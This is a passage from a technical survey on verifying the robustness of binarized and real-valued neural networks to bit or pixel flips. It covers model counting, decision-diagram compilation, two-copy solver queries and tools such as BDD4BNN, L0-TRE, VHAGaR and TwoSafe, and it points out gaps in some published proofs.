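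To measure fairness, Baluta and colleagues encoded two copies of a network that predicts income. The copies receive the same record except for one feature, such as gender, and NPAQ counts how often the predictions agree and how often they differ in each direction. These three percentages should add up to 100. In the 12 published cases, the sums range from 98.4 to 103.1, which again suggests that the errors are far below the tolerance.

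### Can we trust the counter?

*BDD4BNN*, which counts exactly using decision diagrams, checked 115 of NPAQ's estimates. It found that 26 were off by more than the allowed factor, 19 too high and 7 too low. The other 89, or 77%, were within the range, which is close to the promised 80%. But the method is normally much more accurate than that, so 26 misses point to a fault rather than bad luck.

The fault may not be in NPAQ. For one network, *BDD4BNN* reports that on average 97% of the inputs within four flips are adversarial. In another of its experiments, at most 3% of the inputs within four flips were adversarial for four of the ten images. These results contradict each other, so at least some of the supposedly exact figures are wrong.

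Certificates address this kind of uncertainty. Tan and colleagues first proved ApproxMC's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. This proof was needed only once. For each run, the counter writes a certificate containing the number of parity constraints it used and the solutions it found. A separate checker confirms that the solutions are valid and obtains a checked proof that the solver did not miss any. The number of such proofs depends only on the required confidence, not on the size of the formula.

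The random bits must come from a trusted source, because a faulty or malicious program could otherwise pick constraints that produce the wrong count. During this work, Tan and colleagues found that ApproxMC's random choices were slightly biased and that some random seeds could make it loop forever.

Yang and colleagues combined this approach with their solver for native neuron constraints to build ApproxMC-BNN, a counter that needs no helper variables for the neurons. The table compares its certified version with the earlier one, which uses clauses, on the 960 robustness queries. Each tool had 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory.

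| Version | Counts with a certificate | Certificates checked |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| Native constraints | 832 | 827 (86%) |

Most of the improvement is in checking the certificates. A certificate has to list the value of every variable in every solution it records, and the clause encoding adds a great many helper variables. Without certificates, and with memory limited to 4 gigabytes, the native counter solved 868 queries and the clause version solved 770. Yang and colleagues report that the native route was 218 times faster on average, but this average covers only the queries that both routes fully certified, at most 41 of the 960.

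A certified count is still an estimate. The certificate proves that the program ran the algorithm correctly with the given random bits, but those bits may have produced an inaccurate estimate. The guarantee would allow about 165 of the 827 certified counts to be off by more than a factor of 1.8, although the real number is probably much lower. Counts below the listing limit are exact, so a certified count of zero proves robustness.

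### What does a count in a ball mean?

Even an exact count can hide fragility close to the centre, because almost all the inputs in a ball lie at its edge. Counting separately at each distance avoids this and only requires changing "at most d flips" in the formula to "exactly d flips".

The share of inputs that are adversarial can fall as the radius grows, even though their number cannot. For the parity network at 000, the share is 75% at radius 1, 43% at radius 2 and 50% at radius 3. *BDD4BNN* computes the largest radius at which the share stays within a limit such as 3%, and notes that the share may rise and fall. A network can therefore exceed the limit at radius 3 but meet it at radius 4.

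A count also weights every input in the ball equally, which rarely matches how errors occur. Around 000, the majority neuron and the parity network each have 3 adversarial inputs among the 7 within two flips. But if each bit flips independently with probability 0.01, the majority neuron's label changes with probability 0.03% and the parity network's with probability 2.9%, about a hundred times as often.

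Counts at each distance are enough to calculate such probabilities. If N_d inputs at distance d are adversarial and each of n bits flips with probability q, the label changes with probability

N_1·q·(1 − q)^(n − 1) + N_2·q²·(1 − q)^(n − 2) + … + N_n·q^n.

If some bits are more likely to flip than others, we can use weighted model counting, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It gives each literal a weight, here the probability that the bit has that value, multiplies the weights within each solution, and adds up the products. Baluta and colleagues leave this extension of NPAQ to future work.

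The count determines how long a random search for an adversarial input takes. If 11% of the ball is adversarial, the search needs about nine tries on average. The count matters less if an attacker who knows the network chooses the flips, because they can run a SAT solver, which may find the only adversarial input among millions.

Finally, a count depends on whether we compare the network's output with its own label for the original input or with the true label, as *BDD4BNN* does. For one network in that paper, an average of 45% of the inputs within two bit flips were adversarial, but the network had misclassified six of the ten original images. Much of that 45% may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes rather than sensitivity to bit flips.

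## How is robustness computed over every possible input?

Counting the adversarial inputs in a ball measures robustness only at the ball's centre, and a network with 100 input bits has about 10^30 possible centres. Two exact methods cover all the centres at once. Compilation rewrites the network as a decision diagram, a graph from which a program can compute counts and averages. A two-copy query gives a SAT solver two copies of the network and uses it to search for any two nearby inputs with different labels.

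### Reading answers from a decision diagram

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) classifies an input by testing its bits one at a time, always in the same order. Each node tests one bit and has a branch for 0 and a branch for 1, and every path ends at a leaf that gives the output. To keep the graph small, a program merges identical parts and removes any node whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given order of the bits, every Boolean function then has exactly one OBDD.

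The majority neuron's diagram has four nodes and two leaves:

| Node | Bit tested | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | B | C |
| B | x2 | leaf 0 | D |
| C | x2 | D | leaf 1 |
| D | x3 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |

Inputs that begin with 01 and inputs that begin with 10 meet again at D, because in both cases x3 decides the majority.

Counting takes one step per node, from the bottom up. Half of the inputs that reach D end at leaf 1. The share is 1/4 at B and 3/4 at C, which average to 1/2 at A, so 4 of the 8 inputs have label 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the same calculation with weighted averages gives a probability of 0.972 that the label is 1.

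The diagram also gives r(x) for any input. Let a branch have weight 0 if it agrees with x and 1 if it requires a flip. Then r(x) is the total weight of the lowest-weight path to a leaf with a different label. For the input 111, the path from A through C and D to leaf 0 has weight 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and no path to leaf 0 has a lower weight. Building the diagram is the hard part. Once it is built, finding the lowest-weight path takes time proportional to the diagram's size, whereas the same question is coNP-complete for formulas.

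A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can branch on several bits at once. For the majority neuron, one node could test x1 and x2 together. If both are 1, the output is 1; if both are 0, the output is 0; and if they differ, the output is x3. The conditions at a node must cover every case without overlapping, which keeps counting easy. For some functions, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD.

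### How large is one neuron's diagram?

For a binarized neuron, a node only has to record how many literals have been true so far. *BDD4BNN* therefore arranges the nodes in a grid, where a true literal leads one row down and a false literal leads one column to the right. The path ends at leaf 1 after k true literals and at leaf 0 after n − k + 1 false ones. The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 4 for the majority neuron and 154,056 for a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392.

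A Hamming ball is also a cardinality constraint, so the same grid describes it. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (2023), an extended version of the *BDD4BNN* paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built the diagram for a ball of radius 200 around a 784-bit image in 0.06 seconds. An older dynamic-programming method took 1,123 seconds.

With other whole-number weights, the partial sum can take at most W + 1 values, where W is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each of the n levels then has at most W + 1 nodes, so the diagram's size is of order nW. Shi and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind to compile single neurons. In a BNN without zero weights, W equals n and the bound is of order n².

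With real-valued weights, all the partial sums may differ, so there can be up to 2^i of them after i bits. But the remaining n − i bits can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, and two partial sums can share a node if the same amounts would bring both to the threshold. The diagram is therefore widest about halfway down, with at most about 2^(n/2) nodes at that level, or about 10^118 for 784 bits. Rounding the weights to three decimals and multiplying them by 1,000 makes them whole numbers, but the rounding can change the neuron's output on some inputs.

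### Why combining neurons can fail

To combine two diagrams, a program follows both at once. Each node of the result stands for a pair of nodes, so the result can be as large as the product of the two sizes. In the parity network, each of the three hidden neurons has a diagram with four nodes and two leaves, so combining them could give up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 nodes. The finished diagram for the whole network needs only five nodes besides its leaves. One tests x1, two test x2, and two test x3. Each of x2 and x3 has one node for when the number of ones so far is even and another for when it is odd.

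Larger networks are often less fortunate, and the order of the bits can decide the outcome. Take the function (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or …, with 20 pairs, which a BNN with one hidden layer and some zero weights can compute. Its OBDD has 40 nodes if the two bits of each pair are next to each other in the order. If all the odd-numbered bits come first, it has more than two million, because it has to record which of the 20 bits were 1. Finding the best order is NP-hard. (For a single binarized neuron the order makes no difference to the size, since every literal counts equally.)

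No method can build a decision diagram quickly for every BNN unless every #P problem can be solved quickly. Counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard for a BNN but easy on its diagram, so building the diagram quickly would make the counting fast too.

### Averaging r(x) by shrinking sets

Once a program has the diagram, it can compute model robustness, the average of r(x) over all 2^n inputs, without checking them one by one. It starts with R0, the set of inputs with a given label. From each set Rt, it forms the next set by keeping only the inputs whose one-flip neighbours are all in Rt too. An input is in R1 if no single flip changes its label, in R2 if no two flips do, and in Rt exactly when r(x) > t.

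An input with r(x) = 3 therefore belongs to R0, R1 and R2, and contributes 3 to the total size of the sets. Adding the sizes of all the sets for every label and dividing by 2^n gives the average of r(x):

| Network | Label | Size of R0 | Size of R1 | Size of R2 | Size of R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
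| Parity | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This gives (8 + 2)/8 = 1.25 for the majority neuron, 8/8 = 1 for the parity network and (8 + 4 + 1)/8 = 1.625 for the AND of three bits, the same values as before. The sizes also give the fragile share at every radius.

The program must keep only inputs that were already in the previous set. In the parity network, all neighbours of an input have the opposite label, so a program that checked only the neighbours would alternate forever between the four inputs with label 1 and the four with label 0. A constant function also needs a separate check, because its R0 contains every input and never shrinks.

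On an OBDD, swapping the two branches at every node that tests x_i gives the diagram of the set with bit i flipped. The next set is the intersection of Rt with its n flipped versions, so a 784-bit network needs 784 intersections in each round, and the number of rounds equals the largest r(x). For the majority function on any number of bits, every set has a small diagram because a threshold defines it. The diagrams of the intersections may become much larger than the original diagram for other functions, so a small network diagram does not guarantee a fast computation.

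The method also works with two of the alternatives to a uniform average. If the bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, the program adds the probabilities of the sets instead of their sizes. When each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the majority neuron's sets have probabilities 0.972 and 0.729 for label 1 and 0.028 and 0.001 for label 0, which add up to 1.73.

If some bit patterns are invalid, R0 should contain every pattern except the valid inputs with other labels. The sets then shrink as before, passing through invalid patterns where necessary, but the program counts only the valid inputs with the label in question. This gives the correct distances for one-hot features.

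### Two digit classifiers over all 10^77 images

Shi and colleagues also compute model robustness from an OBDD or SDD of the whole network. They used this method to obtain the values of 11.77 and 3.62 for the two digit classifiers described earlier. Both values cover all 2^256 possible images.

The first value is so high that the network must give one label to more than 90% of all images. A single neuron with a similar imbalance can be just as robust. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least 139 of the 256 pixels are black has a model robustness of about 11.7 and gives label 0 to 90.5% of all images. With a threshold of 140, its model robustness is 12.5 and it gives label 0 to 92.5% of images.

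The neuron with a threshold of 140 scores higher than both trained networks. It is useless for telling ones from twos, since handwritten digits usually leave more than half of the pixels white and would nearly all get label 0. A higher average does not mean a better classifier, even when the average is computed exactly. The second network's 3.62 is below the ceiling for balanced functions, so it does not show how that network splits the images.

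### How far compilation reaches

*BDD4BNN* builds its diagrams directly from the neurons' cardinality constraints. It splits a layer's neurons into halves, compiles each half the same way and combines the results. It then connects the layers and produces one diagram per label. The table shows its runs over the whole input space for networks that classify shrunken MNIST digits. The last number in the second column refers to the output layer.

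| Input bits | Neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Time | Diagram nodes in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20, 10 | 12.23% | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32, 10 | 28.63% | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32, 10 | 25.14% | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10, 10 | 27.12% | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10, 10 | 49.16% | over 8 hours | not finished |

None of the networks whose compilation finished would be useful in practice, as guessing gives 10% accuracy. The 36-bit network has 69 billion possible inputs, and a plain program could run it on all of them in roughly 10 trillion machine steps, or about an hour. At that size, the diagram is useful mainly because it can be used to answer further questions without running the network on every input again. Shi and colleagues succeeded with 256 bits on small networks with only two labels, so the number of input bits alone does not determine whether compilation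 is feasible.

Compilation can handle much larger networks when the inputs come from one Hamming ball, mainly because of input propagation. This technique finds the bit patterns a layer can actually produce and compiles the next layer for those patterns only. In a network with 100 input bits and 50 neurons in the first layer, a ball of radius 2 contains 5,051 inputs, so the first layer can produce at most 5,051 of the 2^50 conceivable patterns. Zhang and colleagues compiled this network in less than a second with input propagation. Without it, their program ran for more than 8 hours or used up 256 gigabytes of memory.

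Input propagation may exclude few patterns over the whole input space. On two of the small networks tested, nearly every pattern could occur, so it only added work. Parallel computing helps with large tasks. For a network with 150 hidden neurons and a ball of radius 4, using 39 parallel processes reduced the time from 604 to 37 seconds.

*BDD4BNN* reports speed-ups of 5 to 1,340 times over NPAQ, the approximate counter described earlier. On 100-bit images, the speed-up tends to shrink as the ball grows. For a network with 100 hidden neurons, it fell from 416 times at radius 2 to 5 times at radius 4, where *BDD4BNN* took 662 seconds. The radius-4 ball contains only 4.1 million images, so a program that tested each one in turn could probably have finished in seconds. Yang and colleagues have also built a much faster counter for BNNs since NPAQ came out in 2019.

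For 784-bit images and a network with 180 hidden neurons, compiling a ball of radius 6 took 238 seconds on average, even though the ball contains about 3 × 10^14 images. This was probably feasible because flipping six bits barely changes the sum of a neuron with 784 inputs, so few first-layer neurons can switch and the layer produces few output patterns.

Across all eight networks, which have 64 to 784 input bits, *BDD4BNN* compiled every ball up to radius 4, 75 of 80 at radius 5 and 48 of 80 at radius 6. The rest took more than 8 hours or exceeded the available memory.

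An exact count can also reveal very rare failures. In one experiment with the same 784-bit network, only the 28 pixels in the top row could change, which gives 268,435,456 versions of an image. For an image of a 7, exactly 110 versions changed the label, all to 8. A random sample of 18,400 versions would almost certainly have contained none of these.

*BDD4BNN* reuses its diagrams when it searches for the largest radius that keeps the share of adversarial inputs within a limit. To try a smaller radius, it intersects the existing diagrams with a smaller ball. To try a larger one, it compiles only the inputs at the next distance and adds them. With a limit of zero, which makes the result a certified radius, the radii for correctly classified 100-bit images ranged from 0 to 4. They were often larger with a limit of 3%. On one network, the radius for an image of a 0 rose from 1 to 4.

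For the 784-bit network with a limit of zero, eight of the ten images had a safe distance of 6. One of the other two was not safe against a single flip, and the network misclassified the last. The true distances for the eight could be greater than 6, because 6 was also the largest radius in the compilation tests and the search may have stopped there.

### Learning the diagram by asking questions

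An older approach learns the diagram without looking inside the network. The learner maintains a candidate diagram and uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one chosen input. An equivalence query uses a SAT solver to check whether the candidate and the network disagree anywhere in the region. If they do, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the learner uses it to extend the diagram. Otherwise, the diagram is exact.

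According to Zhang and colleagues, building a diagram takes N equivalence queries and 6N² + N·log m membership queries, where N is the number of nodes in the final diagram and m is the number of input bits. A diagram with 1,000 nodes would take 1,000 solver calls and about 6 million runs of the network. Each run takes little compute, but each equivalence query is itself a verification problem, and the last one has to prove that no disagreement remains between the diagram and the network.

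In learning, the candidate grows towards the final diagram, so learning a small diagram never requires the huge intermediate ones that can arise when combining neurons. So far, learning has worked only for very small networks. With 64 input bits, 5 hidden neurons and 2 labels, it took 403 seconds for a ball of radius 6. *BDD4BNN* needed about 3 seconds for a larger network with 10 hidden neurons and 10 labels.

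### Asking about two inputs at once

A two-copy query avoids building a diagram. In a local query, the original input x is fixed and the solver looks for x′. Here both are unknown. The formula contains the network twice, once for x and once for x′, and requires that

1. x and x′ differ in at most k bits, and
2. the two copies return different labels.

If the formula has no solution, the network has no such pair anywhere in the input space. But by the one-flip argument, every network that outputs at least two labels has such a pair even for k = 1, so without a further condition the query only tests whether the network is constant.

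The usual remedy is to add a third condition, that the network is confident at x. For the majority neuron, an input can count as confident if all three bits agree. With k = 1, suppose the solver sets x1 to 1. Then x2 and x3 are also 1, so the first copy outputs 1 and the second must output 0. At most one bit of x′ can then be 1, so x′ differs from x in at least two places, which violates the first condition. Setting x1 to 0 leads to the same conflict with 0 and 1 swapped. The formula therefore has no solution, so one flip never changes the label of an input whose bits all agree.

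Doubling the network doubles the size of its encoding, and leaving x free also makes the search harder. For inputs near a fixed image, many first-layer neurons cannot switch, so the solver can treat their outputs as constants, but when x is free it usually has no such constants to start from. The benefit is that one proof covers every confident input, including those not in any test set.

### Logic gate networks

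Kresse and colleagues posed two-copy queries for logic gate networks, in which each neuron is a logic gate with two input bits. There are 16 possible gates, because two bits have four combinations and the gate can output 0 or 1 for each. During training, every neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes the method, which replaces each gate with a smooth function of numbers between 0 and 1. For example, AND can become a1·a2. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

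Such a network is easy to write as clauses because each gate needs at most four, one for each combination of its inputs. A single binarized neuron with 784 inputs, by comparison, can require more than a million. Kresse and colleagues used networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, with wiring chosen at random before training. The largest has 900 gates and needs at most 3,600 clauses, or 7,200 for both copies.

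The last layer has a block of gates for each label, and a label's score is the number of ones in its block. The network's confidence is the winning label's share of all the ones. If 90 gates output 1 for one label and 30 do for the other, the confidence is 75%. To compare scores, the formula sorts the bits in each block with a sorting network, so that the ones come first.

The property is the asymmetric form of confidence-based robustness. As described earlier, ε limits how many thermometer steps each numerical column can change, not the total Hamming distance, and the categories must stay the same.

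The printed formula is missing a clause. It uses a variable for each label that can be true only if that label wins, and it forbids the two copies from having the same winner. But it doesn't require either copy to have a winner, so a solver could satisfy the condition by setting all these variables to false. Requiring at least one of them to be true in each copy fixes this. The experiments produced proofs of robustness at confidence levels that some inputs reach, so the program presumably included this requirement.

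Kresse and colleagues tested five prediction tasks on tabular data about people, including income and credit risk. For each network, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which no violation exists. Raising the threshold can only remove violations, so they used binary search and stopped once they knew the threshold to within 0.05. They trained each type of network five times and allowed the solver 8 hours.

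The solver found thresholds for most of the networks, and ε = 1 generally took the longest. A confidence threshold is meaningful only if some valid input reaches it, so Kresse and colleagues also checked whether any did. On the two-label version of the Adult income data, none did for ε = 4 and ε = 5, so the networks were "robust" at those distances only because the property applied to no input. On a version with five income brackets, at least some networks had inputs that reached the threshold.

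A failure at ε = 4 is not necessarily a defect. With 20 levels per column, four steps can cover a fifth of the levels, and all three numerical columns may change together. It may be reasonable to predict a different income for someone whose record has changed that much.

Networks trained on the German credit data were the hardest to verify. Their inputs have 16 features, more than in any other task. The dataset has only 1,000 records, but the number of records does not enter the formula. For networks with more than 150 gates per layer, only some of the queries with larger ε finished in time.

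Kresse and colleagues also measured how layer size affects verification time for fairness, which they tested with the same two-copy formula by requiring x and x′ to differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer made verification much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers added little time. More output gates allow finer differences in confidence, which may make the threshold harder to reason about. They also improve accuracy slightly. The network with 300 output gates reached 83.4%, compared with 82.6% for the one with 150 output gates and larger earlier layers.

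These tasks have at most 16 features, and Kresse and colleagues leave image classification to future work. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* describes how such networks process images by applying small trees of gates at different positions, like convolutional filters. A tree of depth two reads four bits and has three gates, so it needs at most 12 clauses. But with 200 different trees at each of 784 positions, the first layer alone could need about 1.9 million clauses per copy.

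## How is global robustness assessed for networks that are not binarized?

Most neural networks compute with real numbers, so the exact Boolean encodings of BNNs do not apply to them. Their hidden neurons are usually rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Researchers have measured the average robustness of these networks on test images, searched for nearby pairs of inputs with different labels, and estimated failure rates from random samples. Few of these methods measure distance by the number of inputs changed, and the best-known one that does has a gap in its proof.

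### Trying every small set of pixels

Ruan and colleagues built a tool called L0-TRE, which estimates how many pixels an attacker must change in an average test image. A changed pixel may take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each image, the tool starts with t = 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Take every set of t pixels and try a grid of values for them. With a grid step of 0.25, each pixel gets four values, so each set gets 4^t combinations.
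2. For each set, record the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the original label.
3. Rank the sets by this loss of confidence and look at the label for the one at the top. If the label is unchanged, raise the lower bound to t. If it has changed, stop, because the largest safe number of changes is t − 1.
4. To get an upper bound, apply the recorded changes together, starting from the top of the ranking, until the label changes. Then undo any change that the attack doesn't need.
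5. Increase t by one and repeat.

Suppose the label changes after the tool has altered pixels 5, 9 and 2. If restoring pixel 9 doesn't bring back the original label, changing the other two pixels is enough for an attack, so the upper bound is 2. A user can stop the tool at any time and use the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds as an estimate.

A graphics processor can run the network on many altered images at once, but the number of runs still grows quickly:

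| t | Sets, 14 × 14 image | Network runs | Sets, 28 × 28 image | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 | 306,936 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 79 million | 80 million | 5.1 billion |

Ruan and colleagues used values of t up to 3 for MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and up to 2 for full-size digits. On 5,300 of the small images, the average estimate was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 after the last. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image. For one difficult image, the first attack changed 27 pixels, and the second round reduced the gap between the bounds from 26 to 1. On 2,400 full-size images, with a network of tens of thousands of hidden neurons, they report tight estimates for most images after two rounds.

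The upper bounds are also useful as attacks. On CIFAR-10, Ruan and colleagues' method changed 2.62 pixels on average after a single round, fewer than any of the five other methods they tested.

They also applied the tool to five large networks for classifying photographs. On one image, the values ranged from 2 pixels for AlexNet to 15 for VGG-16. But these runs stopped at t = 1, where the tool tests only one changed pixel at a time. The value of 15 therefore depends on how many pixels one particular attack needed, and a better attack might need far fewer.

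### Gaps in the proofs

Ruan and colleagues state that if the tool reports a lower bound of t, no change to t or fewer pixels can alter the label. Their proof assumes that if any change of t pixels alters the label, the one with the largest loss of confidence does too. This is true with two labels, because the label changes when the confidence in it falls below one half. With three labels it can fail:

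| Change | Label A | Label B | Label C | Loss of confidence in A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| First pixel from 0 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 | A |
| Second pixel from 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.02 | B |

A network with two pixels and no hidden layers can produce exactly these scores. The tool would rank the first pixel highest. Changing that pixel leaves the label at A, so the tool would raise the lower bound to 1. But changing the second pixel alone gives label B, so the correct bound is 0.

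The 2019 conference version of the paper uses the same rule and refers readers to the 2018 version for the proofs. The example does not show that any published bound is wrong, and such cases may be rare in trained networks. But an error of this kind can only make a network look more robust than it is, so the average of 2.1 may be too high. The upper bounds are unaffected, because each one comes from an attack that works.

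The error is easy to fix because each run of the network already computes the scores for all labels, so the tool could check the label for every combination without extra runs. It could also rank the sets by the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, which is negative exactly when another label scores higher.

A second gap is that pixel values between grid points go untested. Ruan and colleagues bound the resulting error using a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. With a grid step of 0.25, a pixel value can be up to 0.125 from the nearest grid value. If the original label's lead can change by at most K per unit of pixel value, proving robustness to changes in one pixel requires a lead of more than 0.125K at every grid point. For K = 4, that means a lead of more than 0.5. The published algorithm checks only whether the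 label has changed, not whether the lead exceeds this margin.

Neither gap matters for binary inputs if the tool checks every label. A bit has only two values, so the grid covers both, and the method becomes an exhaustive search of the Hamming ball that works for any classifier. For images with 256 grey levels, the grid could include every level. Testing every change to one pixel of a 28 by 28 image would then take 199,920 runs, but testing every change to two pixels would take about 20 billion more.

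Ruan and colleagues also state that computing the exact distance is NP-hard. To support this, they calculate that a grid search takes (1 + 1/ε)^n runs in the worst case, for n pixels and a grid step of ε. This upper bound on one algorithm's running time doesn't establish NP-hardness, which concerns every algorithm. A proof would have to reduce a known NP-hard problem to this one.

The statement itself is correct, and 3-SAT can be used to prove it. Let each pixel stand for a variable, and let the network add up two kinds of terms:

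- max(0, 1 − the sum of the literals) for each clause, where "not x" has the value 1 − x
- min(x, 1 − x) for each pixel

ReLUs can compute both. The total is 0 at any solution of the formula, and if there is no solution, it is at least 1/2 everywhere. If the total were below 1/2 for a formula with no solution, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would change the sum of literals in any clause by less than 1/2. Some clause must be false after rounding, so its sum was below 1/2 before, and its term alone would exceed 1/2, a contradiction. The network returns one label when the total is below 1/2 and another otherwise, and every pixel of the starting image is 0.5. An attacker who may change every pixel can then alter the label exactly when the formula has a solution.

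The proof that the two bounds eventually meet also needs correcting. It allows the lower bound to reach n, which is impossible for a network that uses at least two labels, because changing all n pixels can turn any image into any other. With the corrected label check, the bounds meet on the grid, because the search finds a successful attack once t is large enough.

### Certificates for a few changed pixels

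A verifier can prove robustness to few-pixel changes without checking every small set of pixels separately. If a network's label stays the same however the pixels in a set change, it also stays the same when only some of those pixels change. The verifier can therefore check a few large sets, chosen so that every small set lies within at least one of them.

For example, any two pixels of a 28 by 28 image lie in at most two rows. There are 378 pairs of rows, each with 56 pixels. If a verifier proves for every pair of rows that no change to their pixels changes the label, it has covered all 306,936 pairs of pixels. For three changed pixels, 3,276 sets of three rows cover all of the roughly 80 million triples. Each proof is an ordinary L∞ problem in which the pixels in the chosen rows may take any value and the others stay fixed.

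*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) uses this idea with more efficient coverings than rows. If the verifier cannot prove robustness for a large set, the tool covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. It handles up to five changed pixels, usually within minutes, though the hardest cases take hours. Follow-up work from 2024 speeds up the analysis by choosing better coverings.

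Randomized smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a version for L0 changes. The network receives only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time, and the final label is the one it returns most often. If it receives 40 of 784 pixels and an attacker changes five, about 23.1% of draws include at least one changed pixel. A label returned in more than 73.1% of all draws on the original image is therefore still returned in more than half of them after the attack.

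This certificate applies to the voting classifier, which may be less accurate than the original network. It is also statistical, because a program must estimate the share of votes from a finite number of draws. The true share could be below 73.1% even if the estimate is above it, so the certificate has a small, chosen probability of error.

Both methods work for bit flips as well as for grey-scale pixels, but they certify only one image at a time.

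### Two copies of a real-valued network

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier called VHAGaR for their confidence-based definition, which requires robustness only where the winning label has a large enough lead. VHAGaR looks for the smallest lead that guarantees robustness across all inputs. It does this by searching for the largest lead among inputs that some allowed change can cause the network to misclassify, since any input with a larger lead is safe.

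The tool writes this as a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network. Each ReLU needs a binary variable that records whether it is active. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, which the second copy doubles. While the solver runs, every successful attack it finds raises the lower bound on the answer, and every range of leads it rules out lowers the upper bound, so a user who stops early still gets a valid range for the answer.

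VHAGaR uses two techniques to narrow this range faster. First, it identifies neurons that must behave alike in both copies. In a small example from the paper, the change blackens one corner pixel of a 4 by 4 image. Only one of the four neurons in the first layer takes that pixel as input, so the other three have the same values in both copies, and the program needs three fewer binary variables. The fourth neuron's value can only decrease, which gives another constraint.

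Second, before the solver starts, the tool runs an attack on many inputs with different leads at once. It adjusts the inputs themselves to increase their leads while keeping the attacks successful. The best result gives the solver an initial lower bound, and the attacked inputs suggest which neurons are likely to be active.

With both techniques, the two bounds met within 72 seconds for an MNIST network with 540 neurons and a change that blackens part of the image. With the basic program, a large gap remained after ten minutes. Across all experiments, with a three-hour limit, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, an existing general verifier. These gaps are differences between scores, so whether a gap is small depends on the scale of the network's scores.

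### Following the difference between the copies

Athavale and colleagues use a faster but incomplete method in their verifier, TwoSafe. It computes ranges for the neurons in each copy and a separate range for the difference between the copies.

The difference matters because separate ranges ignore the fact that the two inputs are close together. One of their examples has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

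max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2).

Basic range analysis puts the output between 0 and 3. With only this range for each copy of the network, the two outputs could differ by as much as 3. If each input changes by at most 0.1, then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each change by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, so this bound is still loose, but it is much tighter than 3.

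TwoSafe represents ranges as zonotopes, in which each value is a constant plus multiples of unknown numbers between −1 and 1. For an input between 0 and 1 that may change by 0.1, it writes

- x = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e2
- x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e3
- x − x′ = 0.05e2 − 0.05e3

The shared term e1 keeps the two inputs close together, while e2 and e3 let them differ by up to 0.1. These expressions cover exactly the allowed pairs. Weighted sums preserve the form of the expressions, and each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a new unknown for the approximation error.

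At the output, a linear program checks whether the two copies could confidently return different labels. The check replaces a confidence of more than 90% with a lead of at least ln 9 (about 2.2) over every other label. Every input with 90% confidence has such a lead, but with five labels, an input with this lead can have a confidence of only 69%, so the tool may have to prove more than the definition requires. If the check is inconclusive, the tool splits the range of one of the unknowns and analyses both halves. It doesn't split the input space itself because that would miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

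The table shows some of the results. The asymmetric property requires confidence only at the original input, while the symmetric property requires it at both inputs. The time limit was two hours.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Allowed change per input | Confidence | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | timed out | proved, 58 s |
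| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | timed out | proved, 6,914 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | out of memory | violated, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | timed out | proved, 11 s |

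In 2024, Athavale and others introduced confidence-based global robustness with an earlier verifier, which handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. On the three larger tasks, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. TwoSafe's largest network has 500 hidden neurons, but its inputs could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The aircraft proofs cover only a small part of the input space, because three of the five input variables were limited to intervals no more than 0.08 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that region for which the network reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. They did find such inputs for the other tasks.

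### Splitting the difference into cases

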